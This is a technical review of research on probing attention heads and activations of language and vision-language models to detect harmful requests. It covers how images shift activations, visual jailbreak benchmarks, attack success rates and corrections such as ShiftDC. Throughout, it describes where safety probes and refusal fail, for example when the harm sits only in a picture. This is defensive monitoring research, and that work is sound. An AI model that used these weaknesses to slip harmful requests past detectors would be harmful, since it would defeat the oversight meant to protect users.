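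Better data alone may not be enough. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, report that probes for chemical and biological weapons requests raised false alarms on harmless scientific text even after training on plenty of it. They attribute this partly to scoring methods in which a few words can determine the result. Their own method averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so one alarming term counts for less, and penalises isolated spikes in harmless text during training. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught about 36% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than an earlier probe. A probe that reads only the last token can't use this method, because the model has already combined the words by that point.

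### Random labels and a test for single heads

Even with well-matched prompts, a probe may score well because it is flexible enough to learn almost anything. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity.

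| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network was far better at the meaningless task but in practice no better at the real one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The same concern applies to the neural-network probes of Li and colleagues, but much less to linear probes on single heads. By a classical result, a linear classifier with 129 adjustable numbers can typically fit random labels for only about 258 examples, fewer than half of the 600 that Wei and colleagues used for training.

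The check needs adapting for whole prompts, because most prompts occur only once. If each one had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of held-out prompts, and the comparison would be uninformative. The random labels must instead be assigned to something that recurs, such as the topic or the opening phrase. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a text, giving each position one random label. In a stricter version, it shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The equivalent for safety probes would be to shuffle "safe" and "unsafe" among prompts with the same sentence pattern. A probe that scores higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones must use something beyond the pattern.

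A probe can have high selectivity while reading only wording, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property of interest. For example, a probe that detected only the full stop at the end of AdvBench requests would do very well on the real labels and poorly on random ones. Low selectivity is also ambiguous, because accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped when the probes read an untrained model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that labelling words at random creates an unnatural task, best solved by pure memorisation.

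A test of individual heads would therefore need matched pairs above all, with whole topics held out as in the XSTest experiment. For each head, researchers could count how often the harmful instruction in a pair scores higher than the harmless one. Like AUROC, this count needs no threshold. A word-count classifier on the same pairs would show how well wording alone still separates them, and training probes on random labels assigned to sentence patterns would show how much each probe can learn from those patterns. The number of pairs also matters, because with only 200, the best of 1,024 uninformative heads would rank about 61% of them correctly by chance.

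A test of individual heads could distinguish between heads with the same probe accuracy. Some of the most accurate heads in Llama2-7B-chat may respond to harmful content and others only to the phrasing of AdvBench, and the rewriting test on whole layers doesn't show which heads are which.

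## Probes trained on image inputs

Probes trained on prompts with images work well in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model where text-trained probes failed. In *Spot Risks Before Speaking!*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads, using image prompts from MM-SafetyBench. More than half of the probes were over 80% accurate.

The heads' activations therefore contain information that separates these safe and unsafe image prompts. That information may not be about harm, because the pictures alone are almost enough to tell the two classes apart.

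### The prompts and the probes

In MM-SafetyBench, the harmful content is mostly in the picture. In one example, the picture names an illegal gambling business, and the written instruction asks only for the steps of the activity shown. The benchmark has three pictures for each of its 1,680 questions: a generated illustration, an image of rendered text, and a combination of the two. Zheng and colleagues used the combination, which usually gets the most harmful answers.

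MM-SafetyBench contains no safe prompts, so they added 1,680 that Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had generated for *The First to Know*. Zhao and colleagues first tried ordinary questions from other benchmarks, but these looked so different from the attacks that telling the two apart was too easy. They then had GPT-4 write 1,800 harmless questions in nine categories, including health, finance and daily activity, and turned them into images using MM-SafetyBench's method.

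Each probe is a logistic regression on one head's activation at the last token of the prompt. The probes were trained on only 10% of the data and validated on the other 90%. With so many validation examples, luck has little influence on which heads score highest.

### Heads that need only two examples

Zheng and colleagues then gradually reduced the training data from 10% to 0.1%, which left two examples. The number of heads above 80% accuracy fell quickly, but a few stayed above it. Over 20 repetitions with randomly chosen examples, the accuracy of these heads was high on average and varied little. Zheng and colleagues call them "safety heads" because their activations separate the two classes well.

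Training on two examples is a stricter test because the probe has almost no information about which differences matter. Suppose a head's safe and unsafe activations form two clouds in 128 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the centres are 4 apart, the best linear boundary is about 98% accurate, but assigning each new activation to the nearer of two examples, one from each class, is only about 65% accurate. Random differences between the two examples, spread over all 128 directions, obscure much of the difference between the classes. If the centres are 6 apart, the best boundary reaches 99.9% and the two-example rule about 80%.

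Accuracy with two examples therefore depends on how large the difference between the classes is compared with other variation in a head's activations. That difference may come from something other than harm. If the safe and unsafe pictures also differ in style, for example, this method could favour heads that respond strongly to style.

### From single heads to a detector

Zheng and colleagues build a detector by concatenating the activations of the best heads and fitting one logistic regression to the result. With 32 heads, the input has 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers, as many as for a probe on the residual stream. The *AISA* detector instead averages the probabilities from separate probes, one trained on each head.

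When the detector flags a prompt, the system adds a warning that tells the model to refuse. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B answered prompts with and without this system.

| Dataset | Malicious, without | Malicious, with | Benign, without | Benign, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 87% | 4% | 95% | 90% |
| VLGuard | 84% | 3% | 98% | 99% |

On MM-SafetyBench, a detector that read activations at the last token was 95.4% accurate, while one that averaged them over the whole prompt was 67.1% accurate.

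These results come from detectors trained separately on each dataset. A detector trained on MM-SafetyBench and applied unchanged to VLGuard was 88.6% accurate, about 10 points below one trained on VLGuard itself. Transfer was best with roughly 16 to 40 heads and declined with more, although accuracy on MM-SafetyBench kept rising. Detectors built from the selected heads transferred far better than those built from random heads.

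Zheng and colleagues take the decline as evidence that only a few heads hold the model's perception of safety, and that the others add noise. But each extra head also adds 128 weights to the detector. Even with 16 heads it has about 2,000, enough to fit a few hundred training examples in many different ways. Some of the decline could therefore come from weights that fit peculiarities of MM-SafetyBench. The comparison with random heads is better evidence for the selection method, because it can hold the number of weights constant.

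### What the pictures alone reveal

Zheng and colleagues also trained detectors on LLaVA's image encoder, which processes the picture before the language model does. On MM-SafetyBench, these detectors were 92.6% to 94.0% accurate, depending on how much of the encoder they used. Detectors trained on the language model's attention heads were only one to three percentage points more accurate.

Zhao and colleagues had already found that CLIP, whose image encoder LLaVA uses, contains a strong signal for recognising attacks, and took this as a sign of "potential bias in the existing datasets". They made their safe pictures with the benchmark's own method, but GPT-4 wrote the safe questions separately, so the safe and unsafe sets could still differ in topic, phrasing or appearance.

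The harm in MM-SafetyBench is supposed to be in the picture, so an encoder that recognises weapons or reads a few printed words could legitimately detect some of it. The encoder's success therefore doesn't prove that the dataset is flawed. But accuracy on this dataset can't show that the language model's heads compute whether a request is harmful, because they may only pass on a distinction already present in the visual tokens.

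A further experiment gives some reason to suspect the dataset. Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier on the heads to distinguish benign prompts and each of the benchmark's 13 unsafe scenarios. It was about 80% accurate overall, but for the health consultation scenario it found practically all of the prompts, and 95% of those it put in this class belonged there. Health is also one of the nine safe categories, so the classifier rarely confused safe health questions with unsafe ones. It did much worse on malware and physical harm, although harm would seem more obvious there. The classifier may have separated the health questions by what they ask, but it may also have picked up differences in how the two groups of researchers produced them.

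The distinction between safe and unsafe instructions is available in the image encoder and in more than half of the heads, and it is still available at the output. Zhao and colleagues trained a linear probe on the scores that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives to every possible first token of its reply. With the original questions, the probe was 90% accurate on their version of the dataset. Even so, the model answered 71% of the malicious prompts.

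### The same pictures with different instructions

On VLGuard, the detectors that used only the image encoder scored exactly 50%. Zheng and colleagues say this is because VLGuard's malicious content can be in the text as well as the image. The dataset's design suggests a simpler explanation. Zong and colleagues paired each of the 558 safe test images with both a safe and an unsafe instruction, so an image-only classifier always gets one of the two right and the other wrong.

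The test set also contains 442 harmful images, but judging by the published numbers, the evaluation appears to have left them out. The undefended LLaVA answered 83.87% of the malicious prompts, which is 468 out of 558. No whole number of answers out of all 1,000 unsafe prompts could give that percentage.

According to Zheng and colleagues, safe and unsafe prompts in the MM-SafetyBench training data differed only in their images, while those in the VLGuard test data differed only in their written instructions. If so, a detector that had learned only the style of harmful pictures would have scored 50% on VLGuard. The trained detector scored 88.6%, so it must have used something in the heads that also responds to text.

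That could be a general representation of harmful requests, but in VLGuard the wording alone may separate most safe instructions from unsafe ones. The safe instructions often ask about the content of the image, while the unsafe ones ask for something harmful. The detector trained on VLGuard could rely on this wording, so its 98.4% accuracy is weak evidence that it uses the image. The transferred detector is less likely to rely on it, because it wasn't trained on VLGuard instructions.

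### Counting safety heads

Zheng and colleagues suggest that vision-language models are vulnerable because they have fewer safety heads than models that process only text. They compared LLaVA-1.5-7B on malicious text alone, the same model on image prompts, and a version that Zong and colleagues had fine-tuned for safety. The original model had fewer safety heads with images than with text, and its refusal rate was 24% lower. It refused 41.9% of malicious image prompts, while the fine-tuned version, which had more safety heads, refused 81.3%.

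Three conditions are too few to show that the number of accurate heads determines how often a model refuses. The first comparison also changes more than whether the prompt includes an image. Removing the picture from an MM-SafetyBench prompt usually removes the harmful content, so the text-only prompts must state the harm in words. Probes may be accurate on more heads for text-only prompts simply because the harm is easier to recognise.

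In the fine-tuned model, frequent refusals may be the reason more heads separate malicious prompts from benign ones, rather than the result. The probes read activations at the last token, which can reflect an upcoming refusal. A model that refuses most malicious prompts will therefore tend to have more such heads, even if safety training did not improve its recognition of harm.

The refusal rates are also hard to reconcile with the paper's main evaluation, where the undefended LLaVA answered 87% of the malicious MM-SafetyBench prompts. That corresponds to a refusal rate of about 13%, not 42%. The two experiments probably used different prompts or criteria for refusal.

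Zheng and colleagues report that switching off the selected heads made the model refuse fewer malicious prompts, with little effect on its general abilities. They describe a 15% drop in the refusal rate in one paragraph, but write in the next that the rate rises steadily as more of these heads are switched off. The abstract and conclusions support the drop.

*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) ranks the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B by their importance for refusal and finds that the most important ones are concentrated in the earlier layers.

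### Newer vision-language models

*One Head to Rule Them All*, the closest follow-up on single heads, uses one head as a detector. It reports stopping more than 98% of unsafe inputs while flagging fewer than 5% of safe ones, across several models. These include LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision, according to the code from AIASLab, the group behind the paper. The method measures how far the head deflects the model's hidden state, so it doesn't need a trained probe.

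In the example code, the unsafe prompts come from VLSafe and the safe ones from LLaVA's training data. Both use pictures from the same folder, so picture style is unlikely to distinguish them. But VLSafe pairs harmless pictures with openly harmful text, so a head could separate the two sources by wording alone. The method may work well in practice, but this comparison provides little evidence that it detects harm visible only in the picture.

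Recent work on newer models has mostly used the residual stream. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compares a prompt's last-token activation with stored examples from about 65,000 text and image prompts. The detector scores each layer by the share of malicious prompts among the nearest examples, then averages these scores over a range of layers. On image prompts in Phi-3.5-Vision, it reached an F1 of 0.99 with no false alarms.

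Azov and colleagues tested the probe on Gemma-4-E2B, a model they had not used to choose their settings. The F1 on images was 0.68 with the original threshold and 0.98 after they adjusted only the threshold, so the activations separated the prompts well. But many of the malicious images contain rendered text, while the benign ones come from visual question-answering benchmarks, so part of the separation may again come from the type of picture.

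*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that cannot be solved from the picture or the text alone. Each group of four prompts combines a safe and a hazardous scene with two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act on it, and only acting on the hazardous scene is unsafe. For example, serving spoiled food is unsafe, but serving fresh food or describing either dish is harmless.

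A probe given only the image scores both requests about the hazardous scene equally, so it can rank the unsafe prompt first in at most half of the groups. The same limit applies to a probe given only the text. The researchers trained linear probes on the residual stream of two models and measured how often the probes ranked the unsafe prompt first.

| What the probe reads | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
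|---|---|---|
| Image only | 47% | 43% |
| Text only | 49% | 50% |
| Image and text, processed separately | 93% | 86% |
| Image and text, processed together | 96% | 93% |

The third row shows that a probe can succeed even if the model doesn't combine the two inputs. If one part of the activations indicates a hazardous scene and another indicates a request to act, a linear probe can add the two, and the unsafe prompt gets the highest total. Processing the inputs together adds three points in the larger model and seven in the smaller one. These results come from a layer about a third of the way through each model. In the last layer, the figures for joint processing fall to 83% and 56%.

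Zhang and colleagues note that the published tests of safety heads, including those by Zheng and colleagues, lack such a control. They also found that a probe with high accuracy on one image benchmark can be almost useless on another. When they trained probes on one of two benchmarks of hazardous situations and tested them on the other, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained on the target benchmark. Even with a new threshold chosen on the target data, the transferred probes caught only 6% to 14% of unsafe prompts at a false positive rate of about 5%.

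These probes averaged the visual tokens, which come before the text and so cannot reflect the request. They had learned what hazardous scenes look like in one collection of pictures. The detector that transferred from MM-SafetyBench to VLGuard used the last token, which can reflect both the image and the text. This may be one reason it transferred so much better.

### Text-trained and image-trained probes compared

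In LLaVA-1.5-7B, probes trained on one text dataset were over 80% accurate on another for about 870 of the 1,024 heads. Probes trained on image inputs were over 80% accurate for at least 513 heads. The two groups must therefore share at least about 870 + 513 − 1,024 = 359 heads. This means that for more than a third of the model's heads, one probe can separate safe from unsafe text and another can separate safe from unsafe image prompts.

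This makes it very unlikely that text-trained probes failed because images remove all the relevant information from the heads. The information could still be much weaker in Li and colleagues' prompts, since their image data differ from Zheng and colleagues'. One study also used small neural networks while the other used linear probes, so the training data isn't the only difference between them.

It is unknown whether text-trained and image-trained probes detect the same signal. A head activation has 128 numbers, so harmful text and harmful pictures could produce differences in unrelated directions. The transfer to VLGuard is evidence for some overlap. Both datasets contain images, so any shift that images cause would affect both and leave the detector's threshold valid. The same shift could make a text-trained probe's threshold wrong when the probe is first applied to images.

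Results from newer models also point to partial overlap. For example, *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that directions based partly on harmful text make models more likely to refuse risky image prompts. However, when Li, Zhang and colleagues searched ten models for individual neurons that contribute to refusal, they found 48 to 130 per model for harmful text and at most nine for harmful pictures. The picture neurons had little consistent effect on pictures from other sources, and may have responded to visual patterns specific to the first dataset.

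Comparing the weights of text-trained and image-trained linear probes on the same head would help settle the question, but neither Li and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues report this comparison.

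## How images change the activations that probes read

Adding an image to a prompt shifts the activations at the last token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the shift is partly towards the side that probes trained on text label safe, which explains some of their failures. In other cases, the model may never have detected that the image makes the request harmful, in which case correcting for the shift can't help the probe.

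### Comparing a picture with its caption

A picture usually adds content to a prompt, so comparing the prompt with and without the picture mixes the effect of that content with the effect of the image format. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, tried to hold the content constant. For each image prompt, they made a text version that kept the written request but replaced the picture with a caption written by a vision-language model. They trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token in every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. The table gives approximate accuracies in the middle layers.

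| Training prompts | Test prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| with captions | with captions | 90% |
| with captions | with images | 60% |
| with images | with images | 65% |

The text-trained probes labelled about 95% of the safe image prompts as safe, but they also labelled about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. Zou and colleagues conclude that images push activations towards the safe side and that the model therefore underestimates the danger.

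A shift in the activations explains some of the lost accuracy, but the larger part seems to come from safe and unsafe activations lying closer together. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts are normally distributed with the same spread, a probe that flags 30% of unsafe prompts and 5% of safe ones has an AUROC of about 0.79, compared with about 0.97 for a probe with 90% accuracy on text. Under the same assumption, moving the threshold would raise accuracy on image prompts from about 62% to 71%, still far below 90%. The probes trained on image prompts learned their own threshold and direction, and they did no better than 65%.

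Zheng and colleagues' detector, which reads attention heads in the same model, was over 95% accurate on image prompts. But the pictures in their dataset were almost enough on their own to identify the label, so the two results may differ mainly because of the data.

### Removing the safety-related part of the shift

Zou and colleagues built a correction called ShiftDC on these measurements. It first computes the shift m between a prompt's activation with the image and its activation with the caption:

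m = x(image) − x(caption)

It also needs a safety direction s, the average activation of safe text prompts minus that of unsafe ones. ShiftDC then subtracts the part of m that lies along s:

x(corrected) = x(image) − (m · s / ‖s‖²) s

The correction leaves the rest of the shift in place, because it carries information about the picture that the model needs to answer questions. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correction lowered the attack success rate on all four kinds of harmful image prompt below. The first three come from MM-SafetyBench, and the fourth is FigStep, in which the picture contains harmful instructions in printed text, worded to invite an item-by-item answer.

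| Picture | Without correction | With ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|
| Generated illustration | 45.4% | 38.0% |
| Printed words | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Illustration and printed words | 70.5% | 43.6% |
| FigStep | 62.4% | 8.5% |

The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, hardly changed (30.5 before and 30.4 after).

These results are weaker evidence about the image activations than they seem. Taking the product of both sides of the second equation with s gives

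x(corrected) · s = x(image) · s − m · s = x(caption) · s

The corrected activation therefore has the same position along the safety direction as the caption version. Suppose safe text prompts lie around +2 on this axis and unsafe ones around −2. A harmful request lies at −1.5 with the caption and at +1 with the image, so the shift is +2.5, and subtracting it gives −1.5. ShiftDC would produce −1.5 wherever the activation was with the image, even if the image had removed all information about harm. Its success means that the model can recognise the harm when a caption describes it.

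The recentring method of D'Incà and colleagues is more informative here, because it subtracts the same average from every image prompt and so can't add information about a particular picture. Computing that average from eight randomly coloured pictures worked nearly as well as using 128. The method also helped LLaVA-1.5-13B, a larger version of the model in which text-trained head probes failed. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of 100 harmful text prompts, so the refusal direction was based on 33 examples. Steering with it still raised refusal of unsafe images by 28 percentage points, while the model kept accepting safe ones.

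Zou and colleagues found that images push activations towards "safe" in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, but D'Incà and colleagues found that images push them towards refusal in Gemma 3. The two studies used different baselines as well as different models. Zou and colleagues compared each image with its own caption, while D'Incà and colleagues compared images with unrelated text instructions.

Zou and colleagues also link the shift to behaviour. The cosine similarity between the average shift and the safety direction was above 0.7 for harmful prompts that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. The causal order is unclear, because activations at the last token also reflect whether the model is about to refuse. A shift towards "safe" could partly be a sign that the model is about to answer, rather than the cause of the answer.

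### The gap between image and text embeddings

Models also differ in how far apart their image and text embeddings are. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, measured this gap by comparing the distributions of image-token and text-token embeddings across all layers. They also recorded how often each model gave harmful answers to 750 harmful prompts with matching images. The correlation between the gap and the rate of harmful answers was 0.71, or 0.78 when they measured the gap after pretraining, the stage that first connects the image encoder to the language model.

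The paper refers to five models but names only four. With five data points, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.46 to 0.98, so it is compatible with no relationship. The models also differ in their training data and in how they connect images to text, and either difference could affect both the gap and safety.

Yang and colleagues then got better evidence from an experiment. During pretraining, they penalised the squared distance between image and text tokens, without using any safety data. This lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate of unsafe answers by up to 16.3% and preserved its general abilities, so the gap probably contributes to unsafe behaviour. It is less clear whether the gap also causes probes to fail, because it is between image and text tokens, while most safety probes read the last token of the prompt.

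### Harmful text with an image attached

A text-trained probe may fail on images because the model represents harm differently in its activations, or because it never inferred the harm from the picture. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these causes.

The best evidence that models still recognize harm when an image is present comes from prompts that state the harm in words. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work relied too heavily on prompts that moved the harm into the picture. (This is not the group that mapped the heads of Llama2-7B-chat.) Such prompts often change the wording too, for example by replacing a request to hack personal devices with a request to "perform this activity". Harms like fraud are also hard to infer from a picture. The change in wording matters less for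 the caption experiment, which kept the written request the same, but the difficulty of inferring harm from a picture still applies.

Wei and colleagues attached images to harmful prompts without changing the wording, then trained linear probes to sort image prompts into three groups: harmless, harmful but refused, and harmful but answered. The probes were nearly perfect in the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about risks or illegality. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse.

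This is convincing evidence that an image does not erase information about harm stated in the text. But the probes may have relied on the harmful wording, so their success doesn't show that the model recognises harm in pictures. They were also trained on image prompts, so a probe trained on text could still have failed on the same activations.

Wei and colleagues also measured how far an image moves each prompt along the direction from refused to answered prompts. Harmless prompts hardly moved, refused ones moved somewhat, and answered ones moved most. Part of this pattern arises because they computed the direction from one of the datasets they then measured, but the pattern also held on MM-SafetyBench. So the image shifts safe and unsafe prompts by different amounts along this direction. If a text-trained probe's weights overlap with this direction, the image can change the order of the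 probe's scores, and moving the threshold won't fully repair the probe.

### Harmless text with a harmful picture

Models refuse much less reliably when only the image reveals the harm. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares responses to the same toxic content shown as text and as images. For pornographic content, Qwen-VL-Chat's rate of safe responses fell from 71% with text to 4% with images. The paper attributes this drop to layers that trigger refusal for text but do not capture the meaning of images in the same way.

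The problem persists in newer models. In a pilot experiment in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text stated the harm, but 53.3% were safe when only the image showed it.

They then read 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B. Half answered harmless questions paired with an unsafe picture, and half answered questions and pictures that were harmless alone but risky together. 37% of the responses ignored the visual cue. For example, one user sent a picture of a woman holding a gun and asked how to get a message across in a high-pressure situation, and the model gave ordinary communication tips. The other 63% dealt with the risky element but raised no concern. In one of these, the model correctly identified a firearm and then explained how to swap its components.

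In both groups, the model seems not to have inferred that the request was harmful, although it recognised what was in the picture in the second group. A probe for firearms might succeed in that group even if a probe for harmful requests failed. This reading is uncertain because activations can contain information that a model's answer doesn't reflect.

Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B the same unsafe picture with two requests of the same intent, one openly harmful and one harmlessly worded. The two requests produced activations that were similar along an axis for the prompt's content but far apart along an axis for refusal. In the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text tokens, while visual tokens with harmful content received only 2.98% of the attention to image tokens.

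These percentages have different baselines, however. If one of ten text tokens is harmful, an even spread of attention gives it 10%. If 18 of 600 image tokens are harmful, an even spread gives them 3%. The comparison is also between prompts that the model refused and prompts that it failed to refuse. The result is consistent with the model overlooking visual cues, but a fairer measure would divide the share of attention on harmful tokens by the share of tokens that are harmful.

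In the paper's steering experiment, vectors based partly on harmful text made the models more likely to refuse risky image prompts. At layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 of Gemma-3-12B, the effect was much larger on risky prompts than on harmless ones. Since both sets of prompts received the same vector, their activations must already have differed in a way that affected refusal. That difference could be a weak sign of harm, but it could also reflect the different benchmarks and topics the two sets were drawn from.

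ShiftDC helped little on such prompts in tests by Xiao and colleagues. On one benchmark of harmless questions with unsafe pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe rate was 34% before the correction and 35% after. On a set where the text and picture were each harmless on their own, the attack success rate rose from 57% to 86%. Judging from the equation for the correction, this may be because ShiftDC has no useful safety signal to copy if the caption leaves out the danger or the model doesn't detect the danger in it.

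*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) also suggests that models can fail to recognize harm in images. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the layers that distinguish harmful from harmless text showed no comparable difference between harmful and harmless pictures. However, the method measures the overall difference in activations, so it could miss a small difference that a trained probe would detect.

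### Words printed in a picture

Pictures of printed words help separate the two explanations. The text prompt is harmless and the harmful content is in the image, but the model has to read words to recognise it rather than interpret a scene. If images in general displaced the signal for harm, probes should do about equally badly on printed words and photographs.

Li, Zhang and colleagues asked ten models, in neutral wording, for the steps of the activity shown in a picture. All ten refused more often when the picture contained harmful words than when it showed a harmful scene. The difference ranged from 6 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B (95% for words against 89% for scenes) to 51 points in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (62% against 10%). This suggests that models often fail to infer the harm from a scene, although some of the scenes may be ambiguous.

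A model can read the words in an image and still not refuse the prompt. D'Incà and colleagues tested five models on harmful pictures from HADES, a benchmark of attacks that print text cues in the image. The models refused 77% to 97% of the prompts when the request was openly harmful, but only 17% to 65% when the same pictures came with a neutral request.

Steering along the recentred text direction raised refusal on the neutral requests to between 59% and 99.5%. The method acts only on activations that point towards refusal after recentring, so many of the activations for these requests must have pointed that way. This looks like displaced recognition, but all the HADES prompts are harmful, and the activations might have pointed the same way if the printed words had been harmless.

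Steering with the text direction also raised refusal rates on harmful videos paired with harmless requests, from 29% to 88% for Qwen3-VL-8B but only from 5% to 12% for InternVL3.5-8B. These figures have the same limitation, because the test contained no harmless videos.

### Recentring a text-trained probe

No published study appears to have recentred text-trained probes on single heads and reported their AUROC on image prompts. Zou and colleagues report the accuracy of text-trained probes on whole layers, and D'Incà and colleagues recentre activations but use an average direction instead of a trained probe. Combining the two approaches would take little compute and could be done on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model in which Li and colleagues found the original failure.

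1. Train a linear probe on each head, using matched pairs of safe and unsafe text instructions.
2. Run a separate set of harmless instructions with and without randomly coloured images. For each head, the average difference between the two activations is the offset d.
3. Score new image prompts with w · (a − d) + b, and compare the accuracy with that of the uncorrected probe.
4. Calculate each probe's AUROC on the same prompts.

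The offset has to be the difference in activations between prompts with and without an image. Subtracting the whole average activation for coloured images would also remove what text prompts have in common, so the probe's threshold would no longer fit the activations.

Subtracting d does not change a linear probe's AUROC, so the two measures reflect different kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues call these "threshold shift" and "ranking collapse", and found both at once when they transferred image-trained probes between benchmarks. In one direction of transfer on Qwen3-VL-8B, a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe prompts flagged 55% to 80% of them, and setting a new threshold fixed the false alarms but not the ranking.

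If a head had a high AUROC but recentring did not restore its accuracy, the offset would probably depend on what the picture shows. Some evidence suggests that picture content matters little. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026) fitted a safety direction in Qwen3-VL-8B on prompts where a tool returns an image, then replaced those images with unrelated photographs, plain black or white images, or noise. The direction still had an AUROC of 0.91, but it was fitted on prompts with images, so this doesn't show that a text-trained direction would do as well.

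The test prompts should put the harm in different places, with a safe counterpart for every unsafe prompt:

| Written request | Added material | What a low AUROC would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | coloured image | the image disrupts recognition of harmful text |
| Neutral | human-written caption, no image | the probe misses harm described in a caption |
| Neutral | the model's own caption, no image | the caption leaves out the harm, if the human-written one works |
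| Neutral | picture of printed words | the signal is lost or changes direction even when the words state the harm |
| Neutral | photograph | the model doesn't infer harm from the scene, if printed words work |

The 558 VLGuard images that come with both a safe and an unsafe instruction would provide enough requests for the first row. With 558 prompts in each class, the best of 1,024 uninformative heads would reach an AUROC of only about 0.56 by chance.

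The last row needs one more check, because the model might represent harm in photographs along a direction that text-trained probes don't read. A new probe trained on photographs could find that direction, but it could also classify the photographs by their style. Zhang and colleagues found that simple colour statistics separate VLGuard's safe and unsafe examples with an AUROC of 0.99. The check therefore needs safe and unsafe photographs that neither colour statistics nor a probe on the image encoder can tell apart by style.

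## Switching off and steering heads

A probe can be accurate on both text and images even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see whether its answers change. These experiments have found heads that refusal depends on, but they give little reason to expect those heads to have the most accurate probes.

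### Readable and used information

Suppose two entries of a head's activation, A and B, are both +1 for every unsafe instruction and −1 for every safe one, and that later layers use only B to produce a refusal. A probe on either entry is 100% accurate. Setting B to zero removes the signal for refusal, but setting A to zero leaves the reply unchanged. Probing can't show which entry affects the reply, because A and B have the same values throughout the data.

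Researchers use two kinds of intervention, ablation and steering. Ablation removes a component or a direction to test whether the behaviour depends on it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an ablation test by Elazar and colleagues, who used a linear probe to find a feature's direction, removed that direction and measured the change in the model's performance. Steering adds a vector to the activations to test whether the addition is enough to change the behaviour.

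Switching off heads and steering them can both give misleading results. If several heads carry the same signal, switching one off may have no effect even though the model normally uses that head. A large steering vector can change behaviour by pushing activations to values they would never otherwise take.

Studies of other tasks have found mismatches in both directions between how accurately probes read a model's activations and how much those activations influence its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the object tokens influenced the answer, but probes read the count from them poorly. In the final layer, probes read the count from these tokens accurately, but the tokens no longer influenced the answer.

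A single probe can also pick up both information the model uses and information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. The features most aligned with a truth probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that mattered most for the model's answers. Ablating features important to both changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear classifier recovered a truth signal perfectly, but small steering vectors along its direction had no measurable effect in two of the models tested.

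A probe can also detect harm from a component's output when that output adds no new information about harm to the residual stream. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) therefore measures both how well a probe detects harm from a component's output and how much better a probe on the residual stream does once the model has added that output. If the probe on the residual stream already has an AUROC of 0.99, adding an output whose own probe has an AUROC of 0.98 may not improve it at all. Maps of probe accuracy by head show only the first measurement.

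### A score for how much a head matters

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, score heads by what happens when they are missing. For a single harmful request, they compare the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the head:

score = Σ p(t) · ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability of token t in the intact model, q(t) is its probability without the head, and the sum runs over all tokens. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if removing the head changes nothing. In a simplified example, a model can start its reply with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal (90%) and one that begins an answer (10%). If removing a head changes these probabilities to 50% each, its score is 0.37. If it changes them to 88% and 12%, the score is 0.002.

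For a whole dataset, Zhou and colleagues find the main directions in the model's final activations on harmful requests, then measure how far these directions turn when they switch off a head.

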